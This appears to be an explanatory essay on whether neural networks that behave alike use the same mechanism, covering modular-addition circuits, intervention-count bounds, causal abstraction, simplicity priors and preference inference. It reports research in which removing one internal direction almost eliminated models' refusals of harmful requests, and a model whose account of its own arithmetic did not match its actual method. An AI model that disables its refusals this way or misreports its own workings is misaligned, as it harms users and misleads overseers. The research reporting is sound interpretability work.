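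The two designs differed in their attention, the part of a transformer that sets how much each input contributes. One design fixed the contributions of the two numbers as equal. The other learned to adjust them according to the input, which gives a transformer a way to multiply. To find out which algorithm each had learned, Zhong and colleagues looked at the scores a network gives to all 59 possible answers before it picks the highest. On a circle where each step is an angle w, the score for a candidate answer c should be

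clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor lowers the scores when a and b are far apart on the circle. In the network with fixed attention, the pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the scores and the clock formula about 75 per cent. The score of the correct answer depended strongly on the distance between a and b in this network, and much less in the other network. Changing the stored position of a affected the scores almost exactly as changing that of b did, as expected if the network uses only their average. The two effects were much less alike in the other network.

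These networks are input–output equivalent only if we count just the answer as output. Someone who could also read the scores could tell them apart without looking inside.

### One algorithm or two

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that clock and pizza are versions of one algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how to identify a number from its remainders. Suppose a number between 0 and 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder allows 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on, the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on, and 10 is the only number in the range that fits both.

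This works because 91 is 7 × 13. The number 59 is prime and has no factors to provide such clues, but each circle gives an approximate one. The three main circles in Zhong and colleagues' pizza network put the numbers in different orders. If the correct answer is 20, each circle gives its highest scores to 20 and its neighbours:

| Neighbours on the circle differ by | Numbers closest to 20 |
|---|---|
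| 7 | 6, 13, **20**, 27, 34 |
| 20 | 39, 0, **20**, 40, 1 |
| 4 | 12, 16, **20**, 24, 28 |

Only 20 appears in every row, so it has the highest total when the network adds up the scores.

McCracken and colleagues found this strategy in transformers of both designs and in simpler networks without attention, with one to four layers. They prove that the number of circles a network needs for a comfortable margin between right and wrong answers grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the numbers in their trained networks followed a logarithmic curve. When they replaced the activity of the hidden units with simple waves fitted to it, the networks still answered perfectly in most cases, though the later layers of the transformers needed a second kind of wave. They liken the algorithm to breadth-first search, which explores a maze one step further in every direction at a time and remains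 the same algorithm when programmers write it with different data structures.

Both groups could be right, because they use "algorithm" differently. Zhong and colleagues mean the computation on a single circle. McCracken and colleagues mean the way the whole network combines its circles, and they blame much of the disagreement on researchers' failure to distinguish Marr's levels. They place the shared strategy at his computational level, but any two programs that add correctly are the same at that level. Since the strategy specifies steps, it seems to belong at the algorithmic level, as a coarse description.

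A later paper with some of the same authors, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), disputes the facts as well. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues examined the clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues published, along with hundreds of their own. They grouped the hidden units by circle and studied each group's activity as a whole. In both the clock and pizza networks, two dimensions accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation, and the activity formed the disc that averaging produces. They conclude that the clock algorithm is possible in theory but does not arise in ordinary training. Their evidence is strong for the first hidden layer, but the later steps could still treat the same disc differently, which could account for the differences in the scores. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*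 (2026) still describes clock and pizza as distinct solutions.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also trained a design that keeps the positions of the two numbers separate instead of adding them. The activity of its hidden units forms a torus, the surface of a doughnut, in four dimensions. They count this as the same kind of mechanism as the disc because flattening the torus in a certain way gives the disc. But flattening loses information. On a 12-hour circle, it moves the pairs (1, 7) and (2, 8) to the same point, while the torus keeps them apart. Buller's definition of strong equivalence requires a one-to-one pairing of states, so by his standard the torus and disc networks work differently.

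Even networks of the same design differ at a still finer level. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains how a network's random starting weights determine which circles it ends up with. This difference doesn't matter for understanding the general strategy, but it does for predicting which sums will go wrong if a circle is damaged.

### Two networks that no test of their answers can separate

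The dispute about modular addition took years of work on tiny networks, which raises the question of how much researchers must test a claim about a mechanism. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a general answer, beginning with a pair of networks whose units are either on or off.

The first network is recurrent and has four units. At each step, every unit takes input from the other three and switches on if an odd number of them are on, with an error rate between 15 and 22 per cent. The second is a feed-forward chain in which each unit copies the one before it with 69.7 per cent accuracy. The experimenter sets the first unit of either network and reads the output two steps later.

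The recurrent network's output is the state of its first unit, which depends on whether an odd number of the other three units were on one step earlier. Each of those three depended in the same way on the first unit and the other two, one step before that. The first unit's original state is therefore counted three times, and every other unit's is counted twice. Counting a state twice doesn't change whether the total is odd, so only the first unit's original state affects the result. Without mistakes the output would always equal the input, but with them it does so 57.8 per cent of the time. The chain has the same success rate, because its two copying steps give the right result when both are correct or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.697² + 0.303², or 57.8 per cent.

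No number of these tests can tell the networks apart. Yet the recurrent network has 0.28 bits of integrated information, the quantity that Tononi's theory identifies with consciousness, and the chain has none. The pair is a small, exact example of the unfolding argument. If the experimenter can also record one unit between input and output, about 17 trials give, on average, odds of 20 to 1 for the right network. Recording all four units reduces this to about four trials. Waiting longer would also distinguish them. By the same arithmetic, after four steps the recurrent network's output matches the input 51.2 per cent of the time, but the chain's matches only half the time, because a new coin toss sets its first unit at every step.

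Recording only some of a network's units may not be enough to identify its mechanism. In a similar network with five units, two of them hidden, the recordings depend only on the product of two numbers that describe how reliable the hidden units are. Values of 0.8 and 0.4 would give the same recordings as 0.64 and 0.5, since both products are 0.32, and recording for longer would not distinguish them. Setting one hidden unit by hand, just once per trial, removes the ambiguity.

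### Counting the parts that carry an answer

He and colleagues then trained 30 recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, to read six binary digits and report after each one whether the number of 1s so far was odd. All 30 were always right. To find out which units carried this information, the researchers used interchange interventions, copying the activity of some units from one run of a network into another.

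Suppose a network has read 1, 1, 0, which contains an even number of 1s, and in a second run has read 1, 0, 0, which contains an odd number. The researchers copy the activity of two hidden units from the second run into the first and let the network read another 1. If the two units carry the information about whether the count is even or odd, the network should now report an even number, as it would have done in the second run. He and colleagues defined the circuit size as the smallest number of units for which this succeeds more than 90 per cent of the time. Ten of the networks had a circuit size of two, nineteen had a circuit size of three, and one had a circuit size of four.

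On these sequences, all 30 networks behave like the two-state parity machine that Moore's methods would recover. They differ in how many units they use to store its single bit of memory. Whether that makes them different mechanisms again depends on the level of description, but the difference would matter to someone trying to alter the memory.

The researchers did the same with six language models that share the architecture of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 144 attention heads, which move information from earlier words to later ones. If a sentence mentions that Mary and John went shopping and then breaks off after "John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". All six did so at least 98.9 per cent of the time. At a required success rate of 90 per cent, GPT-2 small needed three heads to carry the answer. The other five, which Stanford researchers had trained with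 the same recipe but different random seeds, each needed two. These five needed different numbers, two or three, only when He and colleagues raised the required rate to 95 per cent. The evidence that the seed alone changes the number of heads needed is therefore fairly weak. The six models also agree on this task but not on everything they might write, so they are much further from input–output equivalence than the pair of tiny networks.

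### The price of a claim about mechanism

To work out how many interventions a claim requires, He and colleagues consider the mechanism most similar to the real one for which the claim would be false. The information distance, D, is the average amount of evidence that one trial gives against this rival when the experimenter chooses the most informative trials. To keep the risk of asserting a false claim below α, an experimenter who is sure to assert the claim eventually needs at least

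ln(1/α) / D

trials on average. For the recurrent network and the chain, D is zero as long as the experimenter only reads the output after two steps, so no number of trials is enough.

Now take the claim that some pair of heads carries the answer more than 90 per cent of the time, and suppose the best pair really succeeds 95 per cent of the time. In the closest rival, it succeeds exactly 90 per cent of the time. The distance is then

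0.95 × ln(0.95/0.90) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.10) = 0.0167.

With a 5 per cent risk of error, ln(1/α) is about 3, so the experimenter needs at least 180 interventions. If the best pair succeeds only 91 per cent of the time, the gap is a fifth as large and the minimum rises almost thirtyfold, to about 5,200, because it grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap.

Two networks with different circuit sizes may be nearly identical inside, because circuit size jumps at a threshold. With a 90 per cent threshold, the size is two if the best pair succeeds 90.1 per cent of the time, but three or more if it succeeds 89.9 per cent of the time. As one of the GPT-2 models continued training, its circuit size at the 95 per cent threshold went from two to three and back while its accuracy stayed high. Integrated information has the same defect. In one of the small networks, it fell from 1.13 bits to 0.33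 after an arbitrarily small change to one unit.

He and colleagues tested their method on seven newer language models with between 0.4 and 7.6 billion weights. Before each test they registered a claim, such as "at most three heads are enough", and predicted a range for the number of interventions the test would take. They confirmed 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions each, and 89 per cent of these counts fell within the predicted range. Three models from one family recalled the capitals of countries with at least 99.9 per cent accuracy, but the middle-sized one needed exactly two heads, while the smaller and the larger each needed exactly three. Proving an exact number takes many interventions because the researchers have to rule out every smaller set. Ruling out all the pairs of heads in a model took between 100,000 and 300,000 interventions.

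They also studied how models refuse harmful requests. A direction in a network's internal activity is a weighted combination of the numbers the network passes between its layers. In five models, removing a single direction cut the refusal rate for harmful requests from between 65 and 91 per cent to at most 1.4 per cent. Adding such a direction made the models refuse almost all harmless requests too.

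The method gives a firm guarantee, but only for a narrow claim. Researchers often test a circuit on a batch of prompts and measure its success rate. When a claim was false by half a percentage point, this procedure accepted it 38 per cent of the time with 100 prompts, whereas the new method accepted none in 3,600 attempts. But confirming that two heads carry an answer doesn't show what those heads compute or how the rest of the network produces the information they carry. The result also depends on the prompts, the threshold and where the researchers intervene, which was always at the last word of the prompt. And proving that removing one direction stops refusals doesn't rule out that removing a different one would also stop them.

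### The same picture drawn by different parts

Counting heads or units also leaves out how they are organised, which can matter a great deal when someone changes the network. For example, in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Akarsh Kumar, Jeff Clune, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley studied small networks that draw a picture by taking the coordinates of a point and returning its colour. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose images they liked and the site produced new ones by randomly altering the networks behind them. Kumar and colleagues trained other networks in the ordinary way to draw the same images, including a skull, until the pictures were almost identical.

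Plotting the output of each hidden unit as a picture showed how each network built up the image. In the Picbreeder network, the units divided the skull into sensible parts, and changing a single weight could open the mouth or close an eye while leaving the rest intact. In the trained network, the units showed irregular patterns, and changing a weight distorted the skull in ways that had no obvious meaning.

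One network could draw a symmetrical face by computing |x|, the distance from the middle, and using it to draw both halves. Another could learn the left and right halves separately and draw the same face. Changing the shape of an eye would change both eyes in the first network but only one in the second. Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of organisation fractured, because it stores one regularity in several unconnected places. They call a network entangled when changing one feature disturbs others that should be independent of it.

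They hypothesise that large models may have the same problem, and that it might make them worse at generalising and at learning new things. Their evidence comes from networks that each draw a single image, and the Picbreeder networks had gone through many rounds of human selection, which favours designs that change in interesting ways. The experiment does show that ordinary training can produce a network with almost the same outputs but a much messier mechanism, even when a tidy one exists in the same architecture.

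### Asking the model how it works

Language models can also answer questions about themselves, which would be useful if the answers were reliable. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic compared a model's account of its own arithmetic with its internal activity. When they gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the sum 36 + 59, they found two routes working in parallel. One produced a rough estimate of the total, and the other worked out the last digit from the 6 and the 9. Combining an estimate in the low nineties with a last digit of 5 gives 95.

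When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. It probably learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it, but learned to add by being trained to predict the right digits. Nothing in its training required its explanation to match its method. The model may also have taken the question as a request for a standard explanation of the sum, in which case its answer was not really a false report.

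Either way, the explanation is one more output, and it would have been the same if the model had carried the 1. Critics of consciousness theories raised the same difficulty with verbal reports. The circuit that Lindsey and colleagues described is an approximation. They traced it in a substitute network trained to imitate parts of the model in a more readable form, then checked it by intervening on the model itself.

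*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes a finding by Feucht and colleagues that the language model Llama-3.1-8B uses the same base-10 addition mechanism for ordinary sums and for questions such as which month comes six months after August. The paper also warns that researchers use phrases like "the addition circuit" as shorthand for several internal representations that play roughly the same role but differ in detail.

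### Several explanations of one network

Maxime Méloux and colleagues investigated the extent of this problem in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025). They trained small networks on simple logical functions, so that a computer could list all the candidate explanations, and tried the two usual approaches. One is to find a circuit that reproduces the network's answers and interpret its parts. The other is to start with an algorithm and look for parts of the network that behave like its steps. Neither approach gave a unique result. With the first, several circuits reproduced the behaviour of one network, and a single circuit had several interpretations. With the second, several algorithms matched the network, and the same algorithm could match different parts of it.

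A network for "exclusive or", which outputs 1 when exactly one of its inputs a and b is 1, can be explained in more than one way. Suppose a hidden unit P is active when only a is 1, a hidden unit Q is active when only b is 1, and the output is 1 if at least one hidden unit is active. Since P and Q are never active together, "P or Q" and "exactly one of P and Q" both fit the last step on all four inputs. If the network also contains a spare copy of each unit, either version of P with either version of Q is enough to produce every correct output. There are then four smallest circuits, and no reason to call any one of them the real one.

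*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Denis Sutter and colleagues, 2025) examines causal abstraction, a widely used standard for saying that a network implements an algorithm. The standard requires a map that translates the network's internal states into the algorithm's variables. If someone changes a variable, translates the result back into internal states and lets the network continue, the output must change as it would in the algorithm. The paper proves that if there is no limit on how complicated the map can be, then under fairly mild assumptions any network counts as implementing any algorithm. The main assumption is that different inputs leave the network in different internal states, so that the map can tell the inputs apart.

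For example, suppose a layer merely holds copies of a and b and has not yet combined them. A map can relabel each of its four possible states by two new variables, "a exclusive-or b" and "a". The state with a = 1 and b = 0 becomes (1, 1). If an experimenter changes the first variable to 0, the result is (0, 1), which translates back to a = 1 and b = 1. The network continues from there and correctly outputs 0. The layer passes the test for having computed "exclusive or", even though only the map computed it. Anderson's argument about mental images relied on the same fact, that any code that preserves the distinctions between states can replace any other code that does.

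Sutter and colleagues confirmed this with language models whose weights were still random. The models could not complete a sentence with the right name, yet a flexible enough map matched them perfectly to an algorithm for doing so.

### Narrowing the explanations

One reply is to restrict the maps. Most researchers already allow only linear maps, which can rotate, stretch and add up a network's activity but cannot compute functions such as "exclusive or". No linear map could have found "a exclusive-or b" in the layer that only copied a and b. This restriction is reasonable if networks generally store information linearly, and there is good evidence that they often do. But Sutter and colleagues point out that if some information is stored nonlinearly, nobody has a principled rule for how complicated a map may be. A partial remedy is to try the same kind of map on a network with random weights.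 If it works equally well there, its success is little evidence of what training has produced.

Interventions can rule out more explanations. In the "exclusive or" network, an experimenter can force P and Q to be active together, which no input does. If the output is then 1, the last step is "P or Q", and if it is 0, the last step is "exactly one of P and Q". Setting a hidden unit similarly resolved the ambiguity in He and colleagues' five-unit network. Interventions don't always leave a single explanation, however, since some of the competing algorithms that Méloux and colleagues found had passed interventional tests. Researchers can find a unique explanation once they specify exactly what they are looking for. He and colleagues found that in each of the five GPT-2 models that differed only in seed, exactly one of the 10,296 possible pairs of heads carried the answer more than 90 per cent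 of the time.

It may also be possible to show that two networks work alike without first explaining either. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) make variants of each network by altering parts that don't contribute to the task. They then compare internal activity to see whether a network resembles its own variants more than the other network. If it always does, the score is 0. If neither is consistently closer, the score is 1, and the two networks probably share an interpretation.

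They tried this on transformers that decide whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. They built the networks by hand to follow six known procedures, four that sort the list and two that look for duplicates by counting, and made 100 variants of each. Pairs of networks that followed the same procedure had high scores. Pairs that used different sorting procedures scored 0.43 on average, and pairs of one sorting and one counting network scored about 0.01. The intermediate score seems right, since these procedures all sort the list but in different ways.

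The method also separated two families of real language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, which earlier researchers had found to use different circuits to complete sentences with the right name. Scores averaged 0.13 between the families and 0.73 and 0.92 within them, though a few pairs from different families scored unexpectedly high. But to make the variants, Sun and Toneva needed to know which parts of a network don't contribute to the task, and Méloux and colleagues found that this question has several answers. The method also compares internal activity linearly, so it relies on the same assumption as linear maps. Sun and Toneva say that an interpretation always depends on a chosen level of abstraction, and that attempts to do without one lead to absurd definitions of equivalence.

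Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, doubt that a unique explanation is a sensible goal. Biologists describe the same animal in terms of organs, cells or molecules without asking which is its true mechanism. Williams and colleagues argue that researchers should likewise judge a description of a network by how well it supports prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand. Méloux and colleagues were open to a similar standard. This approach works well for the modular addition networks, where the coarse strategy and the details of each circle answer different questions and are compatible. It doesn't help with two descriptions at the same level that make conflicting predictions, such as "P or Q" and "exactly one of P and Q". If someone later adds a unit that switches P and Q on together, at most one of those descriptions will give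 the right output.

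## Can simplicity decide between mechanisms that behave alike?

A sealed box has a button on top and a wire coming out of its side. The wire carries a current only while someone holds the button down. The box may contain a plain switch, or it may contain a radio transmitter that reports each press to a computer in another room, which runs some calculations and radios back an instruction to close the circuit. Suppose the radio never fails and its delay is too short to measure. Most people would still guess that the box contains a switch, because a switch is simpler. When tests can't distinguish between explanations of a mind or a neural network, researchers often choose the simpler one too.

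Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change probabilities, shows what this bet rests on:

P(switch | data) / P(radio | data) = [P(data | switch) / P(data | radio)] × [P(switch) / P(radio)].

The last fraction is the prior odds, the odds before anyone presses the button. The fraction before it compares how probable the results are under each hypothesis. Every result is certain under both, so this fraction is 1, and a thousand presses leave the odds unchanged. Someone who began at 99 to 1 for the switch stays there, and so does someone who began at 99 to 1 for the radio.

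Even a small difference in prediction would change this. If the radio missed one press in a thousand, 5,000 presses without a fault would multiply the odds for the switch by about 150. The hypotheses also make different predictions if the second one doesn't specify what the computer does. A plain switch can only pass the button's state to the wire, but a computer could make the current flash or ignore every third press. Suppose one in fifty of the computers people put in such boxes copies the button. A few dozen presses could then multiply the odds for the switch by nearly 50, because they would rule out most of the other programs. Further presses would add almost nothing. The figure of 50 depends on the assumption about how people program these computers.

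### Solomonoff's prior

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a simplicity prior, a rule that gives simpler hypotheses higher probability before anyone has seen any data. Each hypothesis is a program for a universal Turing machine, written in 0s and 1s, and a program of n bits gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. This is the chance of producing the program by accident if a coin toss decides each bit, so every extra bit halves the weight. The prior probability of a sequence of observations x is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with x:

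M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), summed over those programs p.

To avoid counting anything twice, the sum leaves out any program that only adds bits to the end of another program in the sum.

*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) illustrates the idea with two short Python programs. One prints 0 forever and takes two lines. The other prints ten 0s and then 1s forever, so it also needs a counter and a test. Both fit the data after ten 0s, but the first gets more weight because it is shorter.

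Suppose that only three programs fit the observations 0000. A 10-bit program prints 0s for ever, a 12-bit program does the same by a different method, and a 14-bit program prints four 0s followed by 1s. Their weights are in the ratio 16 : 4 : 1, so the next observation is 0 with probability 20/21, or about 95 per cent. If it is 0, the 14-bit program is ruled out. The other two stay at 4 to 1, because they always predict the same thing. Solomonoff designed his prior for prediction, and swapping the weights of these two programs would not change any prediction.

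### Changing the language

The length of a program depends on the language, within the limit set by the theorem of Kolmogorov's that Eliasmith cited, known as the invariance theorem. Write K_L(x) for the Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, the length of its shortest program in the language L. For any two universal languages L and M, there is a constant c such that, for every x,

K_L(x) ≤ K_M(x) + c.

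Here c is the length of an interpreter for M written in L, since putting the interpreter in front of the shortest M program for x gives an L program for x. The theorem also applies to descriptions of mechanisms, since a description is also a string of symbols.

The constant can be large enough to reverse a preference. Suppose the shortest description of mechanism A takes 200 bits in one language, and that of mechanism B takes 220. The prior then makes A 2²⁰ times as probable as B, or about a million times. In another language A still takes 200 bits, but B takes only 190 because the language has a built-in command for something B does often. The prior now makes B 2¹⁰ times as probable as A, or about a thousand times. The theorem allows this reversal whenever an interpreter for the second language takes at least 30 bits in the first, and practical interpreters take far more. With a 100-bit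 interpreter, the change of language could shift the odds by a factor of about 10³⁰. In a language with a single command for "radio link and computer", the more elaborate box might have the shorter description.

Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff induction* that if two languages are fixed first, the difference in a sequence's complexity per symbol between them approaches zero as the sequence gets longer. But if the sequence is fixed first, the languages can be chosen to make the difference any size.

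The usual reply is that data override the choice of language after finitely many steps. *The Relativity of Induction* (2020) sets out this reply and then disputes it. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a precise version for sequences that a deterministic program generates. The number of wrong predictions is bounded by the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity, so changing the language changes the bound by at most a constant.

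This reply works only when A and B make different predictions. Suppose A correctly predicts every observation with certainty, while B gives each one a probability of one half. If the odds start at a thousand to one in B's favour, ten observations make them about even, and ten more make them about a thousand to one in A's favour. But if A and B always make the same predictions, no number of observations changes the odds. Two investigators who use different languages can then stay at a million to one for A and a thousand to one for B, even though they agree about everything the system will ever do.

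*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues that the language matters only for short sequences, and suggests putting existing scientific knowledge before the new data so that the sequence is never short. This could help with the box if that knowledge includes what people found when they opened similar boxes, but a longer record of button presses would not help.

The reply also requires someone to collect the right data. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* shows that no invariance theorem holds for AIXI, a theoretical agent that uses Solomonoff's approach to choose its actions. With a badly chosen language, AIXI may predict that departing from a fixed routine will lead to disaster. It then never departs from the routine, so it never makes the observations that would correct this prediction.

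The success of Solomonoff's method is also a doubtful argument for simplicity. If a computable process generates the data, the method's predictions almost certainly converge to the right probabilities. Sterkenburg stresses that the proof only requires every such process to have a weight above zero. Swapping the weights of a 10-bit program and a 1,000-bit program would preserve the guarantee. The weights do affect how fast the method learns. Its total logarithmic loss exceeds that of a hypothesis with weight w by at most −log₂ w, which is 200 bits for a weight of 2⁻²⁰⁰. A preference for short programs therefore helps if the process generating the data has a short program in the chosen language, but the theorem gives no reason to expect this.

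No computer can carry out the method exactly, because no program can find the shortest program for every string. Neth shows that computable substitutes lose even the guarantee of eventual agreement. For any computable predictor, a program can generate a sequence that the predictor never learns, by always choosing a bit to which the predictor gives at most an even chance. If the predictor always gives 0 and 1 equal chances, for example, the sequence could be all 0s. Another predictor might get that sequence right from the start, so the two could disagree for ever.

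### Length, speed and size

A short program can take a very long time to run, so some researchers count time as well as length. Leonid Levin's measure, Kt, adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program. According to *The New AI*, Jürgen Schmidhuber's "speed prior" favours the fastest way of describing an object rather than the shortest. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) compares the definitions. A program of n bits that runs for t steps has weight 2⁻ⁿ in Solomonoff's prior, 2⁻ⁿ/t in a prior the paper derives from Levin's measure, and, up to a constant factor, 2⁻²ⁿ/t in Schmidhuber's.

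Suppose programs P and Q give the same output. P is 200 bits long and takes 2⁴⁰ steps (about a trillion), while Q is 220 bits long and takes 2¹⁰ steps (about a thousand).

| Prior | Weight of P | Weight of Q | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff | 2⁻²⁰⁰ | 2⁻²²⁰ | a million to one for P |
| Based on Levin's Kt | 2⁻²⁴⁰ | 2⁻²³⁰ | a thousand to one for Q |
| Schmidhuber | 2⁻⁴⁴⁰ | 2⁻⁴⁵⁰ | a thousand to one for P |

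Schmidhuber's prior gives more weight to the slower program here because the prior counts length twice. Q's 20 extra bits divide its weight by 2⁴⁰, while its greater speed multiplies its weight by only 2³⁰.

Running time also depends on the machine, and by more than a constant. On an emulator that squares every running time, P takes 2⁸⁰ steps and Q takes 2²⁰, so Q's advantage on Levin's measure grows from 10 bits to 40.

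Engineers who build a mechanism in hardware may care more about the number of parts than the length of its description. A fixed circuit of comparators, each of which swaps two numbers if they are in the wrong order, can sort 1,024 numbers. Insertion sort is a very short program, but as a circuit it needs 523,776 comparators, because a fixed circuit must contain the parts for the worst case. Ken Batcher's 1968 design needs only 24,063, but it takes a longer program to describe. A thousand simple logic gates wired at random would form a much smaller circuit than either, yet describing the wiring would usually take more than ten thousand bits.

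None of these measures is right for every purpose. Short programs may deserve more weight if a programmer wrote the mechanism in a hurry, while fast programs may deserve more if the mechanism belongs to an animal that had to respond before a predator arrived.

### Goals and rationality

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, apply simplicity to a case where the choice between equivalent explanations matters a great deal. Engineers would like AI systems to learn what people want by watching what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann suppose an observer already knows a person's whole policy, meaning what the person would do in every possible situation. The observer must then split the policy into a reward function R, which scores each action by how much the person wants it, and a planner, which turns a reward function into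 actions, well or badly.

A smoker lights a cigarette every evening after dinner, but accepts a friend's offer to hide the packet. At least three splits fit this policy exactly. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the score for what she does, then the score for the alternative.

| | Rational agent, reward R | Anti-rational agent, reward −R | Agent with no reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| After dinner: light up / go without | 1 / 0 | −1 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
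| Friend's offer: accept / refuse | 1 / 0 | −1 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Planner | picks the highest score | picks the lowest score | lights up and accepts, whatever the scores |

None of these matches the ordinary judgement that she wants to stop smoking but can't resist after dinner. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a simplicity prior will not favour the ordinary judgement either. Suppose the shortest program for her whole policy is a million bits long. Running a pair's planner on its reward function produces the policy, so no pair that fits can be much shorter than that. Each pair in the table consists of the policy and a few short instructions, such as "score 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else", so all three are close to the minimum.

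The ordinary judgement probably needs much more information, because it has to specify where her will fails and by how much. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. The effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account of what people want would have to quantify each such bias. People also disagree about what counts as rational, and may change their minds when the order of the questions changes. This part of the argument is a conjecture, because nobody has formally defined a reasonable judgement.

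The problem with signs doesn't depend on the conjecture. Any pair, including the ordinary judgement, has a mirror image that reverses both the planner and the reward function and produces the same policy. The reversal takes only a short instruction. Ten extra bits would already mean odds of a thousand to one in Solomonoff's prior, but the extra bits may not be necessary, because an agent that picks the action with the lowest value of −R runs the same program whether we call −R a reward that it perversely avoids or a cost that it sensibly avoids. We can't use simplicity to choose between two descriptions of the same program, though the choice would matter to the smoker if a machine were designed to give her what she wanted.

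Counting running time does not solve the problem either. The rational agent in the table looks slow because it runs the policy once for every possible action to score it, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that a planner can recognise a reward function of this form and run the policy just once. Others have proposed that the planner and the reward function should be about equally complex. This would exclude all three pairs, but one could then use the agent with no reward in some situations and the rational agent in the rest, dividing the complexity in any proportion.

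Looking inside the agent can help distinguish mechanisms that behave alike. In another of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds three kings and two tens. Only a player with the other two tens could beat her, which is unlikely, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have concluded from his manner that he holds the tens. Her call fits both explanations, but if she were a program, an investigator could see whether it estimates its chances of winning from the cards and calls when they are above one half, or estimates them from Bob's behaviour and calls when they are below one half.

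This relies on the parts meaning what their names suggest. A variable called "chance of winning" might hold the chance of losing, and the parts of a brain have no labels. An investigator could also change a stored score and watch what happens. Raising the score for smoking makes the rational agent smoke more, makes the anti-rational agent smoke less, and has no effect on the agent with no reward. But the experiment would only show how the stored numbers affect action. The investigator would still have to decide which of them count as wants.

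### Assumptions about people

Observers usually avoid the problem by assuming something about the planner. A common assumption is noisy rationality, which says that people choose an option with probability proportional to e raised to the power of its value. If one of two options is worth one unit more than the other, they choose it 73 per cent of the time. This rules out the anti-rational agent, since people must choose what they want more often than not. But it also leads the observer to mistake systematic errors for preferences. If a woman smokes on nine evenings out of ten, the observer will infer that she values smoking 2.2 units above going without, however much she regrets it.

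Owain Evans and colleagues allowed for particular weaknesses, such as giving too much weight to immediate pleasure, and inferred these together with the preferences. In one of their examples, a person sets off towards a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way, although another doughnut shop was nearer to where he started. If he had wanted a doughnut all along, he would have gone to the nearer shop, so he probably meant to eat at the café and gave in to temptation. The reasoning is convincing, but it works because Evans and colleagues considered only a few kinds of planner, none of them anti-rational.

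Armstrong and Mindermann also cite a proposal to start with a noisily rational planner and let a learning algorithm adjust it until it fits a person's behaviour. They call such starting points "normative assumptions". People must share some of these assumptions, because they often agree about one another's wants and mistakes even though the same theorem applies to them. The shared assumptions probably come from the similarity between people that also leads us to trust one another's reports of experience.

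### The record of simplicity in science

Scientists have done well by preferring simple theories, but this gives little support for using simplicity to choose between mechanisms that behave alike, because in the best-known successes the rival theories differed in some prediction. In Ptolemy's astronomy, Venus always stays roughly between the Earth and the Sun, so it should never look nearly full. In 1610 Galileo saw it go through a complete set of phases, as Copernicus's theory implied. Tycho Brahe's system, in which the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles the Earth, predicted the same phases, so Galileo's observation did not rule it out. But without additions, Brahe's system did not predict the slight yearly shift in the positions of nearby stars that follows from a moving Earth. Friedrich Bessel measured such a shift in 1838.

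Neural networks can also learn different mechanisms that fit the same data. *Deep learning as program synthesis* describes a network that first memorised sums modulo 113 and, after more training, calculated them with trigonometry. Both methods fitted the training examples, but only the second gave the right answers to new sums.

These cases are evidence that simple theories often predict well. They don't show that the simpler of two mechanisms with the same behaviour is usually the real one, because people who observed only the behaviour could never have checked which one was real. Simplicity may justify ignoring a part that makes no difference to any prediction, as when we merge the redundant states in Moore's machines, but concluding that the part doesn't exist would need further justification.

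Investigators can check a guess based on simplicity if they later manage to examine the mechanism itself, and in biology such guesses have sometimes failed badly. In 1957 Francis Crick, John Griffith and Leslie Orgel proposed an elegant code that cells might use to translate genetic letters, three at a time, into the 20 amino acids that make up proteins. They allowed only triplets that a cell could not misread by starting at the wrong letter. With four letters, the largest possible set of such triplets has 20 members. In 1961 Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei found that the triplet UUU, which this code forbade, stands for an amino acid. The standard code uses 61 triplets for the 20 amino acids, so most amino acids have more than one.

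It is not always obvious which theory is simpler, either. *In defense of epicycles* (Endress, 2023) cites the historian Lucio Russo's defence of Ptolemy's circles upon circles. Adding circles let astronomers calculate planetary positions more precisely, much as adding terms to a Fourier series improves an approximation. Circles were also the most efficient tool ancient astronomers had, because they calculated with ruler and compass.

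### The learner's own primitives

Endress argues similarly that what people find easy to learn depends on the operations their minds already have, and is generally unrelated to what is simple on paper. For example, to make a repetition, one copies a shape and moves the copy sideways. Making a symmetrical figure also requires reversing the copy, yet people notice symmetry more easily.

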